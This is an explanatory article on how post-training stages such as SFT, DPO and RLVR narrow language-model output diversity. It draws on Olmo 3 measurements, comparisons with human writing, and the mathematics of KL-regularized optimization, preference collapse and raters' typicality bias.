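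Their baseline was the SFT model, so their results leave out any diversity the model lost during SFT. Measuring that loss requires comparing the SFT model with the base model.

### Stage by stage through Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity in 13 versions of Olmo 3, all with 7 billion parameters: the base model, three stages each of Think and Instruct, and six versions trained with RLVR directly from the base model. Each model gave 16 responses to every prompt in 15 tasks, which included summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. The table shows changes in mean embedding distance, averaged over the tasks, in percentage points, with the base model set at 100%.

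| Version | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RLVR on the base model | (skipped) | (skipped) | −7 | 93% |

DPO, the only stage here that trains on preferences, accounts for 23 of the 66 points that Instruct lost and for very little of Think's loss. Preference optimization therefore reduces diversity, but narrow demonstration data can reduce it more. All of Think's SFT examples came from two "teacher" models, and a model trained to imitate two similar teachers will write much like them. Think lost the most diversity, 78%, on PRISM, a set of prompts about values and contested topics, where a range of views matters most.

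DPO removed little diversity from Think partly because Think had less left to lose. After SFT, Think had 38% of the base model's diversity, and DPO removed about a tenth of that. Instruct had 62%, and DPO removed more than a third of that. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that once a model's outputs have become less diverse, the preferred and rejected responses are both close to what it already writes, so DPO has little difference between them to amplify. But the two versions also used different preference data, with about 200,000 pairs for Think and 260,000 for Instruct. No experiment swapped the datasets, so it is unknown how much of the difference comes from the starting point.

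Instruct's figure for SFT reflects two rounds of SFT. Its developers started from Think after SFT, not from the base model, so diversity had already fallen to 38% before Instruct's own, more broadly sourced examples raised it to 62%. A second round of SFT can therefore restore diversity, although some of the recovery may come simply from retraining a model that had lost so much of it.

The Think models' written reasoning might by itself make their responses similar. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues made the models skip the reasoning. Accuracy fell by 18 points on grade-school mathematics and by 32 on a harder geometry set, but the answers became no more varied, apart from small gains in variety on stories and on instructions with strict formats. The loss of diversity is in what the models learned, and switching off the reasoning doesn't undo it.

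The versions that skipped SFT and DPO kept nearly all their diversity but improved much less, solving between 50% and 61% of the grade-school problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues had no version with DPO applied directly to the base model, so their results can't be used to measure how much preference optimization reduces diversity on its own.

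All of these figures come from sampling at a temperature of 0.6. The temperature $T$ controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens. The software raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. At $T = 1$, the model's probabilities are unchanged. At 0.6, a choice between two tokens at 60% and 40% becomes 66% and 34%, while one at 90% and 10% becomes 97.5% and 2.5%. The effective number of options drops from 1.92 to 1.81 in the first case and from 1.22 to 1.05 in the second, so a low temperature removes most of the little variety a narrow model has left. Karouzos and colleagues used one setting for all models to keep the comparison fair, but the losses might look smaller at the temperature of 1 recommended for the base model.

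### Varied words, similar stories

The size and even the direction of the change in diversity depend on the measure. On WritingPrompts, a collection of story ideas, Think's score for distinct words and phrases rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80, while its mean embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Its stories became more similar even though their wording became more varied. Part of the rise in distinct wording may be because base models sampled at a low temperature often get stuck repeating a phrase, which lowers any count of distinct phrases.

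The 16 stories from the base model had a Vendi Score equivalent to 6.9 distinct stories, compared with about 2.6 for 16 stories from either tuned model. The contradiction measure changed less, as it did in Kirk and colleagues' experiment, and stories from every version still contradicted one another more often than they agreed. The two measures can differ because two stories about a lighthouse keeper can have incompatible plots and still get similar embeddings.

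Readers would probably prefer Think's and Instruct's stories to the base model's. In pairwise comparisons of stories written from the same ideas, each won against the base model more than 97% of the time. The versions trained only with RLVR kept about all of the base model's variety in stories and won about half of their comparisons with it. The judge was a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, which saw only one pair of stories at a time, so it could not penalize a model for writing nearly the same story for everyone.

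### Removed errors and real narrowing

Some lost diversity is an improvement. If a base model gives eight different wrong answers to a sum and a tuned model gives none, the second is less diverse and better. Karouzos and colleagues separate this effect on six tasks where a program can check the responses. They compute mean embedding distance once over all 16 responses, $D_a$, and once over only the correct ones, $D_c$. The share of the loss that is real narrowing is then

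$$\frac{D_c(\text{base}) - D_c(\text{tuned})}{D_a(\text{base}) - D_a(\text{tuned})}.$$

Suppose tuning lowers the distance over all responses from 0.30 to 0.10, and the distance over correct responses from 0.20 to 0.08. The distance falls by 0.20 over all responses and by 0.12 over correct ones, so 60% of the loss is real and the other 40% comes from removing varied mistakes.

| Task | Share of the loss that is real narrowing |
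|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions with checkable formats) | 83% |
| Three sets of mathematics problems | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | under 10% |

IFEval's high figure makes sense because its checks cover format and leave the content open. Two responses can both pass and have nothing else in common, so most of the variety that training removed did not consist of errors. For stories and questions of value, nobody can separate the loss of errors from the loss of valid variety, because there is no list of correct responses to filter by.

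Real narrowing has a practical drawback even in mathematics. A common way to raise accuracy is to sample many answers and take the most frequent one, which works only if the samples differ. On the grade-school problems, voting in this way added 24 points to the base model's accuracy and 0.4 to Think's. Think had little room to improve there, so a comparison at equal accuracy is more informative. On a set of algebra problems, Think with its reasoning switched off and one of the RLVR-only models both got about 49% right on the first attempt. The RLVR-only model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, voting lowered every model's accuracy because the most frequent answer was often the misconception.

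### Later measurements of the same stages

Several groups have since measured where the loss occurs. In *I've Seen How This Goes*, Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) tested the previous generation, OLMo 2, with 7 billion parameters and a temperature of 1. Their measure does not require embeddings. They give a separate base model ten responses to a prompt in sequence and record how hard the last one is for it to predict after the other nine. They multiply this by a plausibility score so that random text does not count as diverse. On a set of general instructions, the result fell from 0.481 in the OLMo 2 base model to 0.329 after SFT, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after RLVR.

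SFT removed about 32% of the base model's diversity, DPO another 9% and RLVR 1%. On prompts chosen to invite varied answers, SFT removed 23% and DPO 12%. The stages rank in the same order by diversity lost as in Karouzos and colleagues' findings, but the total loss is much smaller, at around 40% compared with around 65%. The totals can't be compared directly, because the studies used different models, temperatures and measures, and Khoriaty and colleagues also cut every response to at most 100 tokens.

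The best evidence for larger models comes from *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026). It tested Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters and another open family, Tülu 3, with 8 and 70 billion, sampling 50 responses to each of the 100 open-ended requests from *Artificial Hivemind*. After SFT, responses to most requests already had an average similarity above 0.7, and DPO and RLVR raised it only modestly. The pattern was the same at every size. The comparison leaves out the base models, which don't answer requests reliably, so it doesn't measure how much SFT itself changed. A high average similarity also has limited room to rise, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that even responses with different ideas score about 0.7.

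In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked models for a single word, such as the name of a tree, and counted exact matches instead of using embeddings. In three open training sequences, SFT moved answers closer to those of other models than any other stage did, and later stages changed little.

Some studies place the loss at a later stage than SFT. Parikh cites a study by Liu that used a different measure and traced repetition within a model to preference optimization, and Karouzos and colleagues cite one in which DPO caused the steepest drop in story writing. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* found that SFT and reward-based training affect different kinds of diversity, one in the model's next-token predictions and the other in its finished outputs. These results are consistent if the largest drop occurs at whichever stage first introduces narrow data,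 but nobody has tested that by using the same responses with each method in a full training sequence.

In a smaller experiment, reported in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to always favour the same side on questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, for example one that puts the individual first and one that puts the group first. SFT, DPO and RLHF all made that side dominant, even on subjects absent from the training data, and SFT did so within a small part of the first pass through the data. The models also became worse at arguing for or choosing the other side when explicitly told to. Because SFT had this effect too, one-sided data can cause the loss without preference optimization. However, the researchers made the data one-sided by design, so the experiment doesn't show how one-sided the data behind a commercial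 chatbot is.

Dierking and colleagues also found that a weaker KL penalty made models harder to steer towards the other side, under both RLHF and DPO. This fits the formula but seems to conflict with Kirk and colleagues' finding that a stronger penalty lowered diversity. Both findings may be right, because Dierking and colleagues measured how well models followed an instruction, while Kirk and colleagues measured how much summaries varied.

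### Whether the base model was already narrow

All the figures for individual stages measure loss relative to the base model, on the assumption that its variety is worth having. Fortier and colleagues dispute this assumption, arguing that the narrowness is already present after pretraining and that SFT mainly reveals it.

To test the idea, they fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, on about 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors covered the five topics they planned to ask about or used the comparisons they expected. The tuned model still favoured one comparison for four of the five topics. They then added one metaphor per topic to the training data. When the added metaphor used a comparison the model already favoured, that comparison became much more common, appearing in between 48% and 92% of its answers. Odd comparisons, such as time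 as a sandwich, did not become common, and the model still compared time to a river.

Prompts alone could produce the same loss of diversity in base models. Asked to complete a metaphor about time, Llama 3.1's base model compared it to things as varied as a rubber band and a worm. When Fortier and colleagues put the words "Sure! Happy to help" in front, 87% of its metaphors compared time to a river. For the base models of Olmo 3 and Qwen3, the most common comparison was to a thief, at 85% and 76%.

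This affects how to interpret the large drop at SFT. An unfinished sentence given to a base model could come from a poem, a forum or a schoolbook, and some of the variety in the model's output reflects this uncertainty. A chatbot always writes as a helpful assistant. Part of the 62% that Think lost probably came from settling on one kind of author, and that part is unavoidable for any useful chatbot.

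It can't be the whole explanation, because Think and Instruct are both assistants, yet after SFT one had 38% of the base model's diversity and the other 62%. The claim that SFT can't introduce new favourites is also too strong for the evidence. The model didn't learn the sandwich example when it appeared once, but it did learn an implausible metaphor for time when Fortier and colleagues repeated it five to seven times. Real SFT sets contain millions of examples, so a phrase that a teacher model often uses will appear in them far more than seven times.

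*Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) looked for variety that survives in tuned models by collecting about 1.1 million poems from 16 open-weight models. Common forms and subjects mostly produced repetitive poems, but the collection as a whole also contained novel ones, and for rare or unusual requests the variety came close to that of human poets. Training seems to have made novel poems unlikely but not impossible. This distinction hardly matters to a user who asks once or twice, but it matters a lot to anyone designing a remedy, because it is easier to raise the probability of something a model can already write than to teach it again.

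### Comparisons with human writing and between models

A base model is a stand-in for what people would write, but Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025) compared models with people directly in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*. They took 742 books from Goodreads, with ten human reviews of each, and had several models write up to ten reviews per book. A classifier marked each review as positive or negative. The share of positive reviews for a book ranged from 0 to 1 among human reviewers. For Llama 2's chat version, it was mostly above 0.85, which means at least nine positive reviews for a book with ten. The effective number of opinions is 1.2 when nine out of ten reviews are positive, compared with 2 when reviews are evenly split.

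They also compared GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet with human contestants on 100 easy problems from a programming contest. GPT-4's correct solutions to a problem used a narrower range of algorithms than people's did. Here the narrowing was partly welcome, because the models' programs were more often correct and efficient than the human ones. Changing the temperature or asking the model to write as a particular person did not remove the effect in either task.

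Wu and colleagues suspect that alignment training is the main cause. Their comparison with human text can't show at which stage the narrowing occurred, because chat models such as Llama 2-Chat have been through both SFT and RLHF. It also compares ten different people with one model sampled ten times. That is the right comparison for a chatbot without personalization, but it would be a harsh test of any single human reviewer.

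*Artificial Hivemind* measures similarity between models as well as within each one. Jiang and colleagues collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of their 100 requests. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our", and two models from Alibaba's Qwen family produced an identical motto for a social media page about success.

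Schaeffer and colleagues' objections to the 0.8 threshold weaken this evidence but do not eliminate it. In the original data, 61% of pairs passed the threshold even with a sampling method meant to add variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also found an average similarity of 0.805 within the 15 newer models they tested, in line with the original result. However, metaphors about time were a favourable example, because time gave the least varied responses within a model of the 12 topics they tried.

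Unlike these studies, Parikh's census has a human baseline for the same prompts, at least for one-word answers. Between July and October 2026, Parikh put 96 requests to 105 models, including models as recent as GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, repeating each request eight times where possible. When the request was for a tree, the answer was "oak" 95% of the time, an effective number of about 1.1 trees. When the request was for any word, the answer was "serendipity" 46% of the time. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories where Parikh could compare them with published records of what people name. The models also tended to leave out people's second choices, such as oranges and tomatoes.

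The 87 models from large laboratories gave the most common answer 64% of the time on average, compared with 56% for the other 18, so small models are not responsible for this repetition. Word frequency alone does not explain it either. If the models had picked among the same answers in proportion to how often the words occur in text, the most common answers would have had an average share of 12% instead of 63%.

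Parikh also scored how predictable each model's answers were from the other models' answers. Within the GPT, Gemini and Grok families, newer releases tended to be more predictable. An answer from GPT-6.1 Sol was about 1.8 times as likely to match another model's as one from GPT-3.5. Claude models showed the same trend up to Opus 4.5, the most predictable of all 105 models, but Sonnet 5.5 is about as predictable as models from several years earlier. Across the families, Parikh found no overall trend in predictability over time after accounting for large and small versions of each model.

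## How the training objective magnifies small preferences

In Olmo 3's Instruct version, DPO removed more than a third of the diversity that remained after SFT. One possible cause is the objective that RLHF and DPO share. Its exact solution can make a model almost always give the answer that only a slight majority of raters prefer, even when the reward model has learned the raters' preferences perfectly.

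### The best possible solution

Written as a sum over the possible responses to one prompt, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The solution takes a few lines of calculus, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out. Imagine moving a sliver of probability from one response to another. At the optimum no such move can raise $J$, so the sliver must be worth the same wherever it goes. Its value on response $y$ is the derivative of $J$, which is $r(y) - \beta \log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)) - \beta$. Setting this equal to one constant for every response and solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

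$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The factor $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the response's probability before this stage of training. A response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, however high its reward. The factor $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ scales the initial probability up or down. With $\beta = 0.1$, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds relative to another response by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The rescaling constant $Z$ is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two responses, and DPO therefore never has to calculate it.

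Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, rewrites the objective in terms of this solution:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on the model being trained. The KL divergence is zero if $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so only $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective. Maximizing reward under a KL penalty therefore pulls the model towards one fixed distribution, and a model that reaches the maximum is exactly as varied as that distribution.

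### Four to one becomes a million to one

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, describes the penalty as a way to maintain diversity and to stop the model from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer. How well it does this depends on $\beta$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if a share $p$ of raters prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, then $e^{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}$ equals the odds among raters, $p/(1-p)$. Putting this into the solution gives

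$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) works through a case in which 80% of raters prefer one of two answers, so the odds among raters are 4 to 1. If the reference model gives both answers the same probability and $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds in the trained model are $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576 to 1, and the answer that 20% of raters prefer appears about once in a million responses.

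Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of $\beta$ at 0.01 to 0.1. *Direct Preference Optimization* used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries. The table uses the formula to show how often the optimal model would give the favourite for other majorities, again with equal reference probabilities.

| Raters who prefer the favourite | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
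| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

With $\beta = 1$ the model reproduces the raters' split. Developers use smaller values, which magnify even a slight lean such as typicality bias, a preference for familiar-sounding text. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the optimal model would choose one of two synonyms nearly all the time even if people barely prefer it. That is too strong at $\beta = 0.1$, where a 51% majority grows only to 60%, but about right at $\beta = 0.01$, where it grows to 98%.

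The same thing happens with more than two answers. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which four policies get 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% support, so the effective number of policies is 2.7. If the rewards match these shares and $\beta$ is 0.1, the most popular policy makes up 99.996% of the optimal model's answers, and the effective number drops to 1.0.

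Whether this amplification is a fault depends on why raters disagree. If 20% of them have made a mistake, a developer wants their choice to disappear. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed in 37% of cases in the dataset they used, and that much of this disagreement is probably random noise, in which case the amplification works like a majority vote. But if a minority prefers a different policy, or a different name for a character in a story, that preference is not a mistake and training should not remove it.

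The million-to-one figure assumes that the reward model accurately reflects the 80-to-20 split. But most preference datasets have a single rater per comparison or publish only the majority's verdict, as Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. The reward model must therefore infer the 80% from many similar comparisons. If it treated every verdict as unanimous, the amplification would be worse, because the optimal odds for a unanimous preference are infinite.

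### When the reference model has a favourite

Slocum and colleagues' example also assumes that both answers start out equally likely. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, drop this assumption. They take the logarithm of the odds, so that the reference model and the reward become two terms in a sum:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

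If the reference probabilities are equal, the first term is zero and the odds grow exponentially with the reward gap. With $\beta = 0.001$, which GX-Chen and colleagues call a common setting in reinforcement learning, a gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other.

If the rewards are equal, the second term is zero, and the odds are the same as in the reference model. This is normal in RLVR, where every correct answer earns the same reward. Suppose a problem has two correct solutions and the reference model writes one of them 15 times as often as the other. The optimal model keeps the same 15 to 1 ratio. Weakening the penalty by lowering $\beta$ lets the model move further from the reference, but it doesn't change this ratio, because $\beta$ only scales the reward gap between the two solutions, which is zero.

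When both the rewards and the starting probabilities differ, $\beta$ determines which answer is more likely. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, a common answer has a reward of 0.75, and an answer about 6.7 times rarer has a reward of 1. The formula gives the rarer answer 20% of the pair's probability at $\beta = 0.5$, 44% at 0.15, 65% at 0.1 and practically all of it at 0.01. The two are equally likely only near $\beta = 0.13$. Strengthening the penalty can therefore reduce variety as well as increase it. This may help explain Kirk and colleagues' finding that diversity fell when they strengthened the penalty, but it can't fully explain it, because a very strong penalty should restore the SFT model's variety.

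### Why a different penalty is not enough

The usual penalty, reverse KL, averages over the trained model's responses. A response that the model almost never produces has little effect on this average, so the penalty for dropping it entirely is small. Forward KL instead averages $\log(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi)$ over the reference model's responses, and it becomes infinite if the trained model gives zero probability to any response the reference model can produce. Many researchers therefore expect forward KL to preserve variety.

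GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this expectation comes from fitting models that are too simple for their target. If one fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks, reverse KL puts the curve on one peak and forward KL stretches it over both. A language model is flexible enough to represent many peaks, so the result depends mostly on how many peaks the target has. With a forward KL penalty, the optimum is

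$$\pi^*_{\text{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)},$$

where $\Lambda$ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to one. Two answers with equal rewards have the same denominator, so the rarer one again gains nothing on the more common one. With unequal rewards, the favourite again takes nearly everything when $\beta$ is small.

But the new penalty does make a difference in between. In the 80-to-20 example, this formula gives the minority answer about 3.5% of responses at $\beta = 0.1$, instead of 0.0001%, and 0.4% at $\beta = 0.01$. Both shares are still far below the answer's 20% support, but at $\beta = 0.1$ a user who asked a few dozen times would probably see it.

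Experiments also disagree. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that RLVR with reverse KL produced a single style of solution, while forward KL produced several and raised accuracy both on the first attempt and over repeated attempts. Accuracy rose similarly with the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence, a symmetrical relative of KL. But in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) ran five RLVR recipes on Qwen and Phi models, including one with a KL penalty and one with a JS penalty, and accuracy rose and then dropped abruptly under all five. Prompts designed to draw out different solution methods showed that the models could no longer use many of them. Huang and colleagues also prove that under either penalty, a large enough reward gap relative to $\beta$ puts almost all of the optimum's probability on one solution strategy. A better penalty may therefore slow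 the loss of diversity, but it can't be relied on to prevent it.

### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term preference collapse for the extreme case in which the model virtually disregards a minority preference. The simplest way to cause this is to drop the penalty. If 51% of raters prefer one answer, that answer has a slightly higher reward, and a model that maximizes reward alone will give it every time. This is the limit of the formula as $\beta$ goes to zero.

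Collapse can also come from the reference model, even with a perfect reward and $\beta = 1$. Suppose the reference model gives one answer 99% of the time and another 1%, and 80% of raters prefer the second. The raters' 4 to 1 preference reduces the odds of the first answer from 99 to 1 to about 25 to 1, so the trained model still gives that answer 96% of the time. As the reference model's 1% shrinks towards zero, the second answer's share of the trained model's responses also approaches zero, despite the raters' preference. Xiao and colleagues show that this bias remains if KL is replaced with any other divergence of the same broad family, which includes forward KL and JS.

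To see how lopsided reference models are, Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses to each prompt from versions of Llama 2 and OPT and compared their probabilities. One response was often overwhelmingly more likely than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. This is weaker evidence of lopsidedness than it looks, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and so shrinks quickly with length. The researchers suspect that differences in length explain much of the gap. A model that can recommend tea in a thousand wordings also gives each one a tiny probability, even if it recommends tea half the time.

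These groups' remedies all change the target. Slocum and colleagues (Soft Preference Learning) and Xiao and colleagues (preference matching) alter the penalty, while GX-Chen and colleagues (MARA) alter the reward.

### How close real training comes

One objection is that no developer trains a model all the way to $\pi^*$. Chen and colleagues measured how far four open chat models, including Llama 2 Chat and Zephyr, were from this optimum. Using pairs of responses that raters had compared, they checked how often each model gave the preferred response the higher probability. The models did so for 40% to 42% of pairs, compared with 93% to 99% at the optimum, taking the median over a range of $\beta$. After a correction for length, the models reached 53% or 54%, compared with 73% to 98% at the optimum. Chen and colleagues also found that DPO rarely corrects the order of a pair that the reference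 model ranks wrongly.

The measured losses of diversity are correspondingly smaller than the formula implies. Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ and asked it for 100 very short stories about a doctor and a relative. The model often, but not always, gave the doctor the same name. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on chat requests with a reward model and two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. The average reward rose from 10.9 to about 15, while an embedding measure of diversity fell from 0.22 to 0.19. The number of clearly different answers per prompt fell from 4.0 to 3.9, which is within the margin of error, and variety in wording rose.

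These results show that the million-to-one figure doesn't describe ordinary chatbots. The formula is more useful for showing which way training pushes. Xiao and colleagues argue that early stopping, which developers already use to limit the damage, reduces the bias but can't remove it, because the training target itself is biased.

Training that falls short of the optimum can also leave a model less diverse than the optimum would. GX-Chen and colleagues gave another Qwen model a reward of 1 for writing either "1" or "2" and 0 for anything else. Because the two rewards are equal, the optimum keeps the reference model's ratio between the two numbers. But across several values of $\beta$ and repeated runs, all but one of the models ended up writing only one of the numbers, usually "1", which the model had favoured from the start.

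Part of the reason is that the objective hardly distinguishes between varied and repetitive correct answers. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that without a penalty, a model that always gives the same correct answer scores exactly as well as one that spreads its probability over all correct answers. Which of them emerges then depends on the course of training. A small penalty only slightly favors the reference model's proportions. An answer that the model samples more often also receives more upward adjustments, much as a song with 12 early plays gets more exposure than one with 8.

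Dymetman adds that a model that can't represent the target exactly may end up much narrower than the target. His example has five possible answers, three of them correct. One candidate model is right 93% of the time and nearly keeps the reference model's proportions among the correct answers, so its effective number of answers is 3.2. Another is right 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time, so its effective number is 1.3. When $\beta$ is below about 0.06, the second model scores better on the objective, because its five extra points of accuracy outweigh the penalty for losing variety.

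### Comparison with a top-k list

A recommender with one place on the screen gives everything to the highest-scoring item, as reward maximization without a penalty does. In an example from *Fair Ranking as Fair Division* (2022), the ranking that is most useful to users gives one item all the exposure, and a second item of substantial relevance gets none. A longer list helps only the items that are included in it. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) gives the example of six job applicants. The three men would be considered relevant by 80%, 79% and 78% of employers, and the three women by 77%, 76% and 75%, an average gap of three percentage points. If attention falls with position $j$ as $1/\log(1+j)$, a common assumption, the women together get 45% less attention than the men. If the page has room for only three applicants, the women get no attention at all.

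A top-$k$ cut is harsher than the training objective when scores are close, because the cut depends only on the order of the scores, while the objective's optimum depends on the gap between them. With equal reference probabilities and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimum gives shares of 55% and 45% to rewards of 0.51 and 0.49. Software also applies the cut exactly every time it sorts a list, while training moves a model only part of the way to its optimum.

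Keeping only the top-ranked items does less damage to diversity across users, because a recommender ranks items separately for each one. If 80% of listeners prefer one song and 20% another, and the recommender can tell the two groups apart, each group sees its own favourite at the top. The effective number of songs across all listeners is then about 1.5, even if each listener gets only one song. A chatbot that knows nothing about its users and has reached the optimum gives all of them the majority's preferred answer, so the effective number of answers is 1.0. The recommender loses its advantage if it can't tell the groups apart.

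A shop can also reverse the cut easily, because it still has the scores. It can lengthen the list, or shuffle items with similar scores so that each sometimes appears at the top, as *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (2020) recommends. In a language model, however, the amplification is part of the weights. Raising the sampling temperature brings back some variety, but it acts on each token separately. Slocum and colleagues' DPO model began to produce non-words at a temperature of 1.4.

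Finally, an item that a recommender ranks too low to show stays in the catalogue unchanged, and a shopper who knows its name can find it by searching. A chatbot's user can likewise ask for a metaphor about time that doesn't involve rivers, but one-sided training can make a model worse at following such requests, as it did in Dierking and colleagues' experiment.

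## Raters' liking for familiar text, compared with popularity in click data

When two responses earn the same reward, the optimal model under preference optimization produces them in the same ratio as the reference model. If raters judged only quality, training should therefore preserve the ratio between two equally good jokes. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that the ratio changes because raters tend to prefer the more familiar of two texts even when quality is equal, a tendency they call typicality bias. If they are right, a reward model that learns raters' preferences perfectly will learn the bias too.

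The idea that raters like familiar text comes from psychology. In the mere-exposure effect, people come to like things they have encountered often. Research on processing fluency finds that people also judge text to be truer and better when it is easy to read.

### How familiarity enters the reward

Zhang and colleagues measure familiarity by the probability that a base model gives a text, since the base model has learned from a huge body of writing what usually follows what. They split the reward into three parts:

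$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + \epsilon(x) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Here $q(x,y)$ is the response's real quality, and $\epsilon(x)$ is noise that is the same for every response to a prompt. The number $\alpha$ is the strength of the typicality bias. When we put this reward into the closed-form optimum, the noise cancels and the last term becomes $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha/\beta}$. This multiplies the $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ that was already there, which gives

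$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{q(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If $\alpha$ is zero, the exponent is 1 and equally good jokes keep their ratio. Any positive $\alpha$ favours the joke that was already more common. With $\alpha = 0.57$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 6.7, so two equally good jokes that start at odds of 2 to 1 end at $2^{6.7}$ to 1, or about 100 to 1. The effective number of jokes drops from 1.8 to 1.02. With $\beta = 1$, the same bias would take the odds only to about 3 to 1.

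The two powers combine only because Zhang and colleagues use the same model as the measure of familiarity and as the starting point for training. Developers usually start preference optimization from a model that has already been through SFT. If raters find text more familiar when the base model gives it a higher probability, training pulls answers towards the base model's most probable answers, which may differ from the SFT model's.

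### The test on HelpSteer

To estimate $\alpha$, Zhang and colleagues needed responses of equal quality. They used the dataset from *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), in which about 200 people rated 37,120 responses from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Zhang and colleagues selected 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model that used the difference in average log-probability per token to predict which response had the higher helpfulness rating.

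The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with the Llama 3.1 405B base model and 0.65 with the GLM 4.5 base model, each with a standard error of 0.07. A response one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair had about a 59% chance of getting the higher rating. An analysis of all 28,283 pairs that controlled for correctness statistically gave estimates of 0.46 and 0.49.

The 100 to 1 odds illustrate the effect and do not predict it, because these figures can't go directly into the exponent. The formula uses the log-probability of a whole response, but the fitted $\alpha$ multiplies an average per token. For two jokes of 20 tokens each, odds of 2 to 1 are a gap of 0.69 in total log-probability and only 0.035 per token. Applying $\alpha$ per token, as Zhang and colleagues estimated it, raises those odds to about 2.4 to 1. Larger gaps per token still matter a good deal. At $\beta = 0.1$,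 a lead of one standard deviation multiplies a response's odds by about 33, in addition to any advantage it had in the reference model.

Switching from totals to averages can reverse the result, as it did when Chen, Malladi and colleagues corrected for length in comparing chat models with raters' verdicts.

### Familiar text or better text

Correctness is only one part of quality. In HelpSteer, coherence correlated with helpfulness at 0.63, and Zhang and colleagues did not match pairs on coherence. Wang and colleagues used how well a base model predicted a text as an automatic measure of coherence. $\alpha$ may therefore partly capture a reasonable liking for clear writing.

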